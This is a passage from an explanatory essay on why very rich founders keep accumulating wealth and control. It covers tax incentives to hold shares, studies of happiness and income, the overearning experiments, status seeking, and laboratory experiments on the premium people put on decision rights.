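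The heirs do even better if the owner keeps the shares until death. US law treats the heirs as if they had bought the shares at the price on the day of death, so nobody pays income tax on the earlier gain. In the example, the heirs would receive shares worth $43.2 billion, before any estate tax.

An owner who needs cash can borrow it, with the shares as security. A loan isn't income, so it isn't taxed. To spend $100 million, the founder would have to sell $125 million of shares and pay $25 million in tax, or could borrow $100 million and keep all the shares. As long as the shares' value grows at least as fast as the interest adds to the debt, borrowing leaves the founder better off than selling, especially if the loan lasts until death. But after a sharp fall in the share price, like the one that hit Musk's fortune in June, the lender can demand more security or sell the shares.

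Norwegian owners seem to have responded to a similar incentive. According to research that Fagereng and colleagues cite, companies paid unusually large dividends in 2005, just before a new tax on them, and private companies kept far more of their profits afterwards. They also cite studies in which people spent much less of a capital gain than of a dividend of the same size. Tax may explain part of that difference, but people may also spend what arrives in their bank accounts and leave the rest alone.

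Selling shares usually means losing votes as well as paying tax, and a founder may care more about the votes. Keeping the shares is risky, because a fortune held in one company can collapse with it. But an owner who could live comfortably on a hundredth of the fortune can ignore that risk.

None of the tax reasons explains why people don't give their shares away. In the United States, donors who give appreciated shares to a charity generally owe no tax on the gain and can often deduct the gift from their taxable income. A founder who doesn't want the money therefore has a tax reason to donate shares directly instead of selling them first.

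### What happens when the return falls

If fortunes grow because their owners hold on to them, a lower return should slow their growth. It might also change how much people choose to save, and in economic theory the change could go either way. A lower return makes saving less rewarding, which is a reason to save less (the substitution effect), but it also leaves people poorer later on, which is a reason to save more (the income effect).

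Ring (2024), in *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving*, tested this using Norway's wealth tax, a yearly charge of about 1% on wealth above a threshold. In 2010 the tax authorities began estimating house values with a formula that treated whole districts as units. Similar houses on opposite sides of a district boundary could therefore get quite different valuations, and their owners different tax bills. Ring compared these neighbors, adjusting for past house prices in case one side was richer.

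For each extra krone of tax, the households increased their yearly financial saving, net of debt, by 3.76 kroner, though one krone would have been enough to offset the tax. Most of the increase came from earning an extra 2.37 kroner after tax, and those extra earnings came entirely from people staying in work, for example by retiring later. Ring also found that a higher tax rate on the last krone of wealth made people save slightly less, but the larger total bill had a stronger effect and made them save more.

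About 15% of Norwegian taxpayers were liable for this tax, and the average household in the study was close to retirement. These people had a standard of living to protect. A 1% tax on Musk's $890 billion would cost him $8.9 billion a year, but at a 5% return his fortune would still grow by over $35 billion, and he wouldn't have to cut his spending. So the income effect that kept Norwegians at work would hardly change how much he worked if he cared only about consumption. If billionaires worked harder to make up for such a tax, that would suggest they want the wealth itself, or something other than consumption that it can pay for.

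### How much of carrying on needs no appetite for more

A founder who retires at 50 with $10 billion and spends $50 million a year would have about $40 billion at 80, assuming a 5% annual return and ignoring tax. The founder would make no financial decisions in those 30 years except to sell enough shares to cover the spending. On a rich list, this person would look like someone who couldn't stop accumulating wealth.

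So the growth of a very large fortune is poor evidence of greed or any other motive. Some owners may also fail to give because giving takes more effort than keeping the money. But that can't explain why an owner would look at good ways to give the money away and turn them down.

This doesn't explain nearly as well why wealthy people keep working. Buffett didn't need to be chief executive for his fortune to stay near the top of the Forbes list, and most founders could hire somebody to replace them. A founder might believe, perhaps rightly, that the shares would do worse without them. But then they are working to make an already enormous fortune larger, and they can't be doing it for the pleasures of consumption. Musk still runs several companies rather than just holding his investments, and his pay plan at SpaceX offers him more shares.

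## Satisfaction, comparison and rank

Founders may keep working for money they will never spend because being richer makes them happier. Psychologists have debated since 2010 whether happiness keeps rising with income. Most of their data come from people who earn less than $200,000 a year, so applying the results to billionaires involves a lot of guesswork.

### Does happiness level off?

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey from 2008 and 2009, which asked people whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry or sadness for much of the previous day. The $75,000 figure was approximate, because it was the midpoint of an income band from $60,000 to $90,000. Unlike daily happiness, people's ratings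 of their lives as a whole were higher among richer people across the full range of incomes.

*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no plateau in feelings either. Killingsworth's phone app signaled people at random moments and asked how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". He collected 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults. Average happiness rose almost linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain. The slope was 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that.

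Killingsworth suspected that the older result came from the yes-or-no questions, because someone who already answers "yes" to feeling happy can't report feeling happier. He and Kahneman then reanalyzed the app data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they found the plateau only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. They suggest that higher incomes don't relieve some of the miseries that remain, such as bereavement or depression. In the middle of the distribution happiness rose steadily with income, and near the top it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

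All of these effects are small. The correlation between income and average happiness in the app data was 0.09. The median person in a household earning $250,000 was about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person in one earning $15,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

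### What a doubling is worth to a billionaire

Going from $15,000 to $250,000 takes about four doublings, so each doubling goes with roughly 1.2 points. Happiness is then a constant plus 1.2 × log<sub>2</sub>(y), where y is income, and the gain from one more dollar is proportional to 1/y. This is the standard marginal utility formula with ρ = 1, if we take reported happiness as a measure of satisfaction and substitute income for consumption.

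The table extends this pattern to the very rich, assuming that a fortune yields an income of 5% a year.

| Change in yearly income | Equivalent change in wealth | Doublings | Gain on a 100-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $15,000 to $250,000 (observed) | – | 4.1 | 5 |
| $50,000 to $50 million | To $1 billion | 10 | 12 |
| $50 million to $100 million | $1 billion to $2 billion | 1 | 1.2 |
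| $50 million to $44.5 billion | $1 billion to Musk's $890 billion | 9.8 | 12 |

On this pattern, happiness keeps rising with income, but each equal gain in happiness requires a larger increase in income. An extra $1 million a year would raise happiness by about five points for someone with an income of $50,000 and by about 0.04 of a point for someone with an income of $50 million.

Suppose a founder's $10 billion fortune would grow by 10% a year if they stayed in the job and 5% if they left. After ten years, they would have $25.9 billion by staying or $16.3 billion by leaving. The difference is two thirds of a doubling, or about 0.8 of a point, which is a small gain for ten years of work unless the founder enjoys running the company.

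Every row of the table except the first is an extrapolation. Only 1.2% of the people in Killingsworth's 2021 sample reported incomes above $500,000, and he pooled them into one group. An income of $50 million is a hundred times that cutoff. He also compared different people at one time, so his data don't show that anyone became happier by getting richer.

The best evidence that money itself raises satisfaction comes from lotteries, where chance decides who gets it. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the gain showed no sign of fading. But even a large lottery prize is tiny next to a billionaire's fortune, and the winners weren't already billionaires, so the study doesn't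 show whether more money makes billionaires more satisfied.

### Satisfaction among the rich

Killingsworth has since tried to extend the curve to wealthier people. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compares 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two wealthy samples, of 2,129 and only 49 people. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), the wealthy groups rated their life satisfaction between 5.5 and 6 out of 7 on average, compared with about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

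Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?* explains that both wealthy samples came from earlier studies, and that neither group had reported its feelings from moment to moment. The smaller sample came from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans in 1983, when it took $125 million to get on the list. For *Happiness of the Very Wealthy*, Diener, Horwitz and Emmons (1985) wrote to 100 people on the list and 100 people picked at random from phone books in the same places. They heard back from 49 of the rich and 62 of the others. The average family income of those 62 was $36,000.

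The rich respondents said they were happy 77% of the time, against 62% for the comparison group. On life satisfaction they averaged the equivalent of 5.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, against 4.7. This gap is about the same as in Killingsworth's comparison, and here both groups answered the same question, which makes his result more believable. But on another question in the survey, about how people felt about their own happiness, the gap was only half a point, and 37% of the rich scored below the comparison group's average. One man with an enormous self-made fortune said he could not remember ever being happy. Half of the rich people contacted never replied, and we can't know whether they were happier or less happy than those who did.

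Killingsworth's larger wealthy sample is more useful for studying whether people who are already rich gain anything from getting richer. It comes from *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), which used two surveys of millionaires in 17 countries, with 2,129 and 2,026 respondents.

| Net worth, first survey | Life satisfaction, out of 7 | Net worth, second survey | Happiness, out of 10 |
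| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.5–2.9 million | 5.79 | $1–1.9 million | 7.81 |
| $3–7.9 million | 5.81 | $2–4.9 million | 7.87 |
| $8–14.9 million | 5.97 | $5–9.9 million | 7.72 |
| $15 million or more | 5.84 | $10 million or more | 8.03 |

After adjusting for age, sex, marriage, retirement and country, Donnelly and colleagues found that people in the second survey with more than $10 million were happier than those in the lowest wealth band by 0.16 of a standard deviation. Researchers usually call a difference of around 0.2 small. In the first survey, the difference was 0.15 for the third band and 0.10 for the top band, though the top band's result could have been due to chance.

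These differences are much smaller than the logarithmic pattern would predict. BNN Bloomberg's figures for low and middle earners imply a gain of very roughly 0.2 points on the 7-point scale for each doubling of income. Everyone in the top band of the first survey had at least five times as much wealth as anyone in the bottom band, which is more than two doublings. If wealth worked like income, the top band should have been about half a point more satisfied, but the difference was only 0.05 points. The Forbes respondents, with at least $125 million each, also scored about the same as these millionaires, although the surveys asked different questions and were nearly 30 years apart.

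Rich people seem more satisfied than everyone else, but among the rich, a larger fortune goes with little or no extra satisfaction. Nobody has shown whether that holds for billionaires. The top band in these surveys covers everyone with $15 million or more.

How people got their money mattered about as much to their happiness as how much they had. Donnelly and colleagues counted inheritance and marriage as unearned sources. In the first survey, people whose sources were all earned averaged 5.88 out of 7, and those whose sources were all unearned averaged 5.66. In the second, the scores were 7.89 and 7.66 out of 10. These differences may not mean that earning more would make a founder happier, because the surveys recorded how many sources people named, not how many dollars came from each, and people who build fortunes may have been happier to begin with. Retired millionaires in the second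 survey were slightly happier than the rest, even after adjusting for age and wealth, so the results don't suggest that people need to keep working to enjoy having earned their money.

Many respondents nevertheless expected more money to help. In the second survey, Donnelly and colleagues asked everyone who hadn't rated their happiness at ten how much more wealth would raise it by one point. Of the 166 people with over $10 million who answered, 40% said no increase would, and 35% said they would need at least twice as much as they had. The answers were much the same among people with $1 million to $1.9 million. The richer group should have been closer to their targets if these were fixed sums, so people's targets seem to have grown with their fortunes.

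### Working out of habit

People may also keep earning without asking whether they want more. In *Overearning* (2013), the behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee and three colleagues tried to isolate this tendency in the laboratory by removing the good reasons for earning more than one needs, such as saving for emergencies, providing for heirs or liking one's job.

In the experiment described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), each participant first sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music. They could earn chocolates by pressing a button that interrupted the music with an unpleasant sawing noise. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses and low earners for every 120. In the second phase, participants could eat the chocolates they had earned but couldn't take any away, and they knew this from the start.

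The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while the low earners earned 2.5. These averages imply that the high earners pressed the button about 215 times, when about 85 presses would have earned everything they ate. The low earners pressed it about 300 times. The high earners did less work, but they could have cut back much more, since they earned chocolates six times as fast. Hsee and his colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", which means working until one feels tired instead of until one has enough.

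In a second experiment, participants earned jokes that all had to appear on screen within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many couldn't read them properly. The best number to earn was about 6.6. People who started straight away earned 11.3, while those who were first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and ended up happier.

The third experiment capped earnings. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that when participants reached 12 chocolates, the computer told some that they had hit the limit and others that they could continue. The capped group could keep pressing the button without earning more, but they listened to less noise and more music, and they were happier. Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn’t spend so much time working* reports that people earned an average of about 9 chocolates with the cap and 15 without it, but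 both groups ate 7, so the extra chocolates went uneaten.

Founders resemble the high earners in the chocolate experiment in one way. Both are paid at such a high rate that any normal amount of work produces far more than they can use, so someone who works until they are tired will accumulate a huge surplus. Knowing that they have enough may not stop them. According to HuffPost, the high earners had predicted that they would eat 3.75 chocolates, and they still earned almost three times as many. Thinking ahead helped in the joke experiment, but there a surplus spoiled the reward, whereas surplus chocolates and shares do no harm.

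The differences are larger, though. The leftover chocolates were worthless to the person who earned them, whereas a founder can leave surplus shares to children, give them to a university or use the votes that come with them. Pressing a button to hear a saw is dull and unpleasant, but many founders like their work. The task was also over in one sitting, while a founder's accumulation over 30 years is hard to call mindless, because the founder has to decide many times whether to sell the company or step down, and journalists, bankers and spouses will all raise the question.

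*Overearning*, an article from the management consultancy Aubrey Daniels International, objects that the researchers generalized much too far from a narrow task they gave to students. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that his team was not claiming its result applied directly to real life. The experiments show that people can earn more than they want even when they have no reason to, but they are weak evidence about why someone runs a company at 70. The cap suggests asking whether a founder would keep the job if it could never make them another dollar. A founder who would is not behaving like the people in the laboratory.

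### Wanting to be ahead

The oil tycoon H. L. Hunt thought $200,000 a year bought everything worth having. People usually also credit him with saying that money is just a way of keeping score. The two remarks are consistent, because people can still use money to see who is ahead when it no longer buys them anything they want.

A person who wants to be ahead of others has no fixed amount to reach, unlike a person who wants ten houses, because the others' fortunes keep changing. Suppose two people each have $10 billion, and one fortune grows at 9% a year, about as fast as the total in UBS's count, while the other grows at 5%. After ten years the first person has $23.7 billion and the second has $16.3 billion, so the second has fallen behind despite gaining $6.3 billion.

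We can write this as a formula in which satisfaction depends on log(w/R), where w is a person's own wealth and R is the wealth of the people they compare themselves with. If both double, satisfaction stays the same. If someone who makes $1 billion starts comparing themselves with other billionaires instead of their old neighbors, R may rise as much as w did. This would explain why satisfaction rises so little with wealth among millionaires, and why their targets rise. But Donnelly and colleagues didn't ask whom their respondents compared themselves with, and the same pattern could arise if people get used to what they have.

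Diener and colleagues favored comparison as an explanation for a different puzzle. Richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any given time, but Americans as a whole had not become happier as their incomes rose dramatically after the Second World War. That makes sense if happiness depends on having more than other people. Economists have since disputed the pattern, so it supports the comparison explanation less strongly than it seemed to in 1985.

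People may want a high rank for the respect it brings. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed research on whether everyone wants status, which they define as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. They concluded that the desire is fundamental, in part because people's well-being, self-esteem and health seem to depend on their status. They distinguish status from financial success and from power, which can make people obey someone they don't respect.

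Money is only one source of status for billionaires. A founder who wants admiration might get more of it by curing a disease or giving the fortune away than by adding another $10 billion. The desire for status explains continued accumulation only if the people whose opinion the founder cares about judge others by their wealth. Many people can be respected at once, but a founder who wants to be more respected than everyone else will always have someone to overtake until they rank first.

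Rank explains little about why the richest person keeps accumulating wealth. In October, Musk had far more than he needed to be first. He might worry about losing his lead when share prices fall, or he might measure himself against something other than the Forbes list. Rank better explains the behavior of people close to their rivals, such as someone in tenth place who could soon be ninth or eleventh.

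Seeing money as a sign of success, or wanting higher status, doesn't seem to make people happy. In Killingsworth's 2021 data, people who thought that money indicates success in life were less happy on average than those who didn't, and he found no income level at which they were happier. But their happiness rose more with income than other people's did. If that relationship is causal, they have a stronger reason than most to earn more, even though they would be better off not caring. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who saw their own status as high had better psychological health, while people who aspired to higher status had worse. Neither study was about billionaires, and unhappy people may be more drawn to money and status in the first place.

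### How much people say they want

Economists often assume that human wants have no limit. Bain and Bongiorno tested this in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022) by asking 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". Bain explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (2022) that they worded the question as a choice between lotteries so that people wouldn't think about the work or risk of getting rich. The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last, and the researchers told people the chance of winning was the same for each.

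Someone with unlimited wants should always choose $100 billion, since it costs no more than the other prizes. Between 8% and 39% of people did so, depending on the country. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that 32% of Americans chose $100 billion in the first of the two surveys.

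Many people picked $1 million or $10 million and few picked $1 billion, but the number rose again at $100 billion. This suggests that some people have satiable wants, which a limited amount of money can nearly fulfil, while others have insatiable wants and always prefer more. Some people who chose the top prize may also have just seen no reason to turn down free money.

Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel found a similar limit by a different method in *Do people believe that you can have too much money?* In five studies with a total of 1,504 people, they asked how happy people would expect to be after lottery wins of various sizes. On average, expected happiness peaked at a win of about £10 million and fell for larger ones.

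But people may misjudge what would satisfy them if they were much richer. Ordinary people think $10 million would give them an ideal life, yet most of the millionaires with more than $10 million who answered Donnelly and colleagues' question thought they would need more money to be one point happier. The questions were different, and most of those millionaires were already fairly happy. Still, someone who says at 25 that $10 million would be enough may, like Carnegie, keep accumulating money once they have it.

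Bain and Bongiorno's respondents with unlimited wants tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. They were more likely than others to say they would use the money to address social problems, although most would have spent it on themselves. They didn't rank helping others higher among their values than other respondents did. These findings are a reason to be cautious about billionaires who say they are accumulating wealth for humanity's sake, but they don't prove that those billionaires are insincere, since some of the people who chose $100 billion presumably meant to give it away.

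Whether people chose the top prize did not depend on their education or social class. But the samples came from ordinary communities, and hardly any of the respondents can have owned even $10 million, so this result may not hold for rich people. The survey does show that a wish for unlimited wealth is common. Even 8% of the world's adults would be several hundred million people, and there are only a few thousand billionaires, so all of the billionaires could have insatiable wants without being a rare kind of person.

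## The wish to keep control

The people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey who wanted unlimited money also tended to value power and independence. Founders who own their companies have money, status and control, so it is hard to tell which of these they are trying to keep. But a person can have one without the others. A founder who has sold the company for cash has money but no longer controls it, and a widely admired scientist may have high status without being able to hire an assistant. Control consists of decision rights, meaning the authority to make choices, rather than the outcomes of those choices.

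Founders who refuse to make way for a better manager seem to give up money to keep control. But they might also be protecting their reputation, or they might doubt that the other manager is better. Economists have tried to rule out such alternative explanations in laboratory experiments.

### An experiment that removes the outcome

Authority usually helps people get what they want, so someone who holds on to it may care only about the results. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment designed to measure how much people value authority beyond its results. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne.

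One player, the principal, starts with the right to decide and may give it to the other player, the agent. Whoever then holds the right picks one of two projects and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Effort e costs that player ke² points, where k is a small constant, and costs the other player nothing.

The experiment has ten versions with different payoffs. In one of them, k is 0.01. If the principal's preferred project succeeds, she gets 220 points and the agent gets 190. If the agent's preferred project succeeds, those amounts are reversed. If either project fails, each player gets 100.

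A principal who keeps the right earns the most on average by choosing an effort of 60, which gives her 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points. If she delegates, the agent will presumably pick his own project, and his effort e will give her 100 + 0.9e points on average at no cost to her. This equals 136 when e is 40, so if she cares only about her average earnings, she should delegate to an agent who will put in more than 40 and keep the right otherwise.

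She has to name the lowest effort at which she would delegate, without knowing the agent's choice. She gives up the right to decide only if his effort is at least that high, and his actual effort then determines her chances. Naming a higher minimum can't make him work harder. It can only leave her with the right when she would rather have given it up, so her best plan is to name the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the right and delegating. Suppose she names 60 instead of 40. An agent who puts in 60 would earn her 154 points on average, so she seems to want an extra 18 points for giving up her authority.

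She might have other reasons for naming 60, such as a dislike of risk or concern about what the agent earns. The experimenters therefore turn her choices into two lotteries, both of which include the agent's payoffs. One has the payoffs and odds she would face if she kept the right, and the other has those she would face if she delegated at exactly her minimum. She doesn't know that the lotteries come from her choices, and neither involves any authority to keep or give away.

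For each lottery, she names the smallest guaranteed sum she would accept instead of playing. The computer then draws a random sum. If that sum is at least as large as hers, she receives it, and otherwise she plays the lottery. She can't gain by naming a false figure, because her figure affects only whether she plays, not the sum the computer draws.

Let K be the sum she names for the lottery that matches keeping the right, D the sum she names for the lottery that matches delegating, and V the value she puts on authority itself. At her minimum, keeping and delegating are equally good to her, so K + V = D, and V = D − K. If she cares only about outcomes, V is zero and K equals D. Her attitudes to risk and to the other player's earnings already affect both sums, so they can't explain a gap between them.

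### How large the premium is

Dividing V by K gives the premium as a percentage. It averaged 16.7% in the original experiment and 17.0% among the 60 individual principals in Cologne. In the version above, a risk-neutral principal with a 17% premium would demand an effort of about 66 from the agent instead of 40.

Buffat and colleagues also had 30 pairs of people share the principal's role, and both people had to agree on every decision. The average premium was about the same as for individuals, but it was 8.6% in the 21 pairs that worked together smoothly and 38.7% in the nine pairs in which somebody felt excluded or gave up. Nine pairs is a small sample, and something else about them may have caused both the conflict and the high premium. But if conflict does make people more reluctant to give up authority, an owner who is fighting with the board may be especially unwilling to leave.

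The premium was similar in the five versions with payoffs about twice as large as in the other five. But participants in Cologne earned only about €25 for the whole session, and people who would give up a euro or so to keep authority in a laboratory might not give up a sixth of a fortune to keep it outside one.

The task is also complicated, and a principal who sets her minimum too high by mistake will look as if she values authority. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, used a much simpler method with 1,422 people online. They adjusted one of two lotteries until a participant found them about equally good, then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between them rather than let another person choose. Participants had almost nothing to gain from choosing, but 53.8% would pay to do it. Another 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to have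 someone else choose.

The average premium in this study was 5.0% of the expected value of the decision, much lower than 17%. Mistakes in the harder task may explain part of the difference, but the simpler task also gave participants less to control. They chose neither a project nor an effort level, and their decisions didn't affect anyone else's earnings. Participants also differed widely in how much they valued choosing. Those who wanted to choose would pay 14% on average to do so, while those who didn't would pay 9% to avoid it. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz found that the wish to choose for oneself was widespread in all nine countries they studied, but much stronger in some than in others.

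### Betting on oneself

Founders often say they stay because nobody else would do the job as well. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) tested in *The Control Premium* whether people still prefer to rely on themselves when they don't believe they would do better than someone else.

For their 2012 working paper, Owens and colleagues showed participants logic questions from their own quiz and a partner's quiz for 15 seconds each. Participants estimated the chance that they, or the partner, would later answer each question correctly. They then chose whether to bet on one of their own questions or one of their partner's, and won $20 if that question was answered correctly. The screen showed their earlier estimates but not the questions, so they had no new reason to change their minds. A participant who had given herself a 60% chance and her partner 65% but still bet on herself gave up an expected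 $1.

Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of choices, but would have done so in 56.4% if they had followed their own estimates. On average, they were willing to give up a premium of 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to rely on themselves. Overconfidence can't explain this, because their estimates already reflected it. In the working paper, the most common premium was zero and only somewhat more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, so a minority accounted for the average.

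The premium hardly fell when the researchers gave participants the partner's own estimate, his score on an earlier quiz and the share of people who had got the question right. Knowing less about their partners therefore seems to explain little of why people bet on themselves.

### Ruling others or not being ruled

A founder with most of the votes has the final say over everyone else in the company. A person might want this position to command other people or to avoid taking orders from them.

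Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to separate the wish for power over others from the wish to be free of others' power. They repeated Bartling and colleagues' experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. Some principals faced a human agent. Others faced a computer program, so they had no power over anyone and no one had power over them. A third group faced a program that made decisions on behalf of a human who could only wait for the result, so these principals had power over a person, but no person could make decisions for them.

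Subtracting one group's premium from another's gives an estimate for each motive. The value with the program alone measures the wish to carry out one's own decisions. The table gives the results in points.

| Motive | France | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying out one's own decisions | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Having power over another person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Not being subject to another person's decision | −1.1 | −12.1 |

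Only the estimates in the top row were clearly different from zero. The principals wanted to keep the decision even when the only alternative was a program that chose its effort at random. Ferreira and colleagues had expected all three motives to matter. The result makes it more likely that part of the premium comes from people setting the minimum badly, since they could do that with any kind of agent. Ferreira and colleagues checked several other explanations, including a dislike of leaving things to chance, and none accounted for the result. They warn that people may still want power in ordinary life for the status and recognition it brings.

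Other experiments suggest that it does matter who would decide instead. Neri and Rommeswinkel found in *Decision Rights* that most participants valued decision rights because they disliked interference, not because they enjoyed power or freedom of choice. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the other person with a coin toss, the average premium fell by half, which may also be relevant to whether people would let AI decide. Nine psychological studies in Europe, the United States and India point the same way. People who gained autonomy wanted power less afterwards, while people who gained influence over others did not.

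Still, some people do enjoy power over others. In *Preferences for power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) found that a substantial fraction of people accepted lower payoffs to have power over others, even when it brought them no other benefit. In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) measured how common this is among 1,800 people in six countries. Participants chose between giving two strangers 2,000 points each and giving one stranger 3,000 and the other an amount that varied. Once the researchers had found two divisions that a participant liked equally, they asked how much the participant would pay to choose between them for two new strangers, instead of letting someone else choose. The division chosen didn't affect the participant's own earnings, and nobody else would learn what the participant had done.

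Of the 1,514 people for whom the researchers found such a pair, 41.4% would pay for the power to choose, 39.8% would pay nothing and 18.8% would pay to avoid it. Those who would pay for the power would give up an average of 8.2% of their endowment. They also tended to put less weight on equality and to look more favorably on strong leaders and army rule. The average across everyone was 2.5% of the endowment, half the 5.0% that Freundt and colleagues found for choosing on one's own behalf, although the two studies' percentages are of different sums.

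So the typical person probably cares more about running their own affairs than about running other people's. This may not be true of billionaires, since none of these experiments studied them. The desire to command others, though weak on average, may be strong among people who set out to build large companies.

With enough money, a person can also have most kinds of autonomy without running a company. Someone who has sold a company for $1 billion never has to take another order, and in some ways is freer than a chief executive, who has to deal with customers, regulators and shareholders. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* describes research by M. Ena Inesi and her coauthors in which people with plenty of choice in their own lives sought power less. If that holds for the very rich, they should be among the people who seek power least. A founder who stays on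 anyway may want autonomy in one particular thing, such as how to design a rocket, which money alone doesn't provide. If not, a desire for command itself becomes a more likely motive.

### What tycoons have said about power

Rich people have often said that they wanted power. Carroll collected several such remarks, many of them from the historian Frederic Cople Jaher. Jaher concluded that power was the greatest thing the founders of the richest American families got from their wealth. The financier James Stillman said of the late nineteenth century, "'Twasn't the money we were after, 'twas the power." Howard Hughes called money "the measuring rod of power". Vanderbilt was more specific in his warning about giving away the surplus, because he described how a person loses control.

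Like Carroll's other quotations, these don't come from a random sample of rich people. The speakers may also have been flattering themselves, since playing for power sounds grander than liking money. Stillman went on to call it "a great game", so he may have enjoyed the contest as much as the power. Jaher also wrote that making and keeping money was a strong motive in itself, and that John D. Rockefeller vowed as a boy to accumulate a fortune.

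Tycoons who say they want wealth to do good deserve more suspicion, because the claim serves them so well. Carroll quotes a 1714 letter in which Lady Mary Wortley Montagu told her husband that it was a sort of duty to be rich, since riches were another word for power and gave one the power to do good. But he also points out that wealthy people did found universities and large foundations. Montagu treats power as a means, so her remark is compatible with wanting control only for what it can achieve.

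Even sincere people may not know how much they would pay for control. Freundt and colleagues gave participants several standard questionnaires, including one on the desire for control, and the answers didn't predict who would pay to choose.

### What control costs an owner

Suppose a founder has a $10 billion stake and, as in the laboratory, wants a 17% premium to give up control. The founder would reject any successor expected to make the stake worth less than $11.7 billion, and so might give up as much as $1.7 billion to stay. If the pattern in the happiness data holds, that extra money would add only about 0.3 of a point on a 100-point scale, so even a mild preference for control could keep a billionaire in the job.

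Unlike the principals in the laboratory, the founder also doesn't bear the whole loss from keeping control. If a founder with 42% of the equity and most of the votes, like Musk at SpaceX, ran a $100 billion company in a way that made it worth 5% less, the founder would lose $2.1 billion and the other shareholders $2.9 billion. But investors who foresee the problem may pay less for the shares when the company first sells them, and then the founder bears part of their loss in advance.

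Founders face a similar choice much earlier, when they are not yet rich. Suppose a founder owns all of a small company that could grow to be worth $100 million without outside money. Investors offer enough to make it worth $1 billion, but they want most of the votes, and the founder's share would fall to 15%. If the founder accepts, they would have $150 million, but the board could dismiss them. If they refuse, they would keep full control but give up $50 million, which might still make a difference to how they live at that stage.

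A founder's choice to keep control is hard to interpret from the outside. If companies whose founders kept control turned out to be worth less, that control may have held them back. But investors compete hardest to fund the most promising companies, so founders with poor prospects may have kept control because nobody offered them much for it.

Shares with extra votes let a founder raise money while giving up less control. They are also better evidence of a founder's motives than the size of a fortune is. The extra votes usually carry no extra claim on the profits, so a founder who insists on them wants control, though possibly for a good reason.

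### Good reasons to keep control

Some owners are right that a successor would do worse. They may know the business better than anyone they could hire, and a hired manager with few shares has less to lose from a bad decision. Others may sincerely but wrongly believe this. Owens and colleagues could separate people's beliefs from their preference for control because they asked for the beliefs first and paid for accurate ones. Nobody does this with founders, whose wish to stay may also lead them to believe they are irreplaceable.

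An owner may also need control to finish something that other shareholders would stop. For example, shareholders who wanted profits within ten years might well vote to spend money on satellites instead of Musk's planned settlement on Mars. An owner who cares about Mars therefore has a reason to want a majority of the votes, even if they don't enjoy giving orders. Some owners, like some rulers, may also want to keep control because they fear what others would do to them without it.

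Different offers would tempt owners with different motives. The table shows how owners with only one motive each would probably respond.

| Offer | Thinks successors would do worse | Wants to finish a project | Dislikes interference | Enjoys command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A successor who has clearly done better elsewhere | Accepts, if the record is convincing | Accepts, if the successor shares the goal | Refuses | Refuses |
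| Extra votes that lapse once the project is finished | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| A much smaller company with no outside shareholders, in exchange for the large one | Refuses | Refuses, unless the project can move too | Accepts | Refuses |

Real owners have several motives at once, and they can refuse to hand over control for reasons other than wanting to keep it. An owner might doubt that a manager who did well at a car company could run a rocket company, or might not trust lawyers to define when a project is finished. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that an owner wants to stay in command. The evidence gets stronger if the owner turns down a series of strong candidates, each for a different reason.

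How owners prepare for their deaths can also suggest whether they keep control for the sake of the project or because they enjoy command. If they want the project to outlast them, they have every reason to train successors and let them make real decisions, even if the successors are not as good yet. But a capable successor makes it easier for everyone else to ask the owner to leave, so an owner who enjoys command has a reason to put this off.

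## Who is left at the top: the effect of selection

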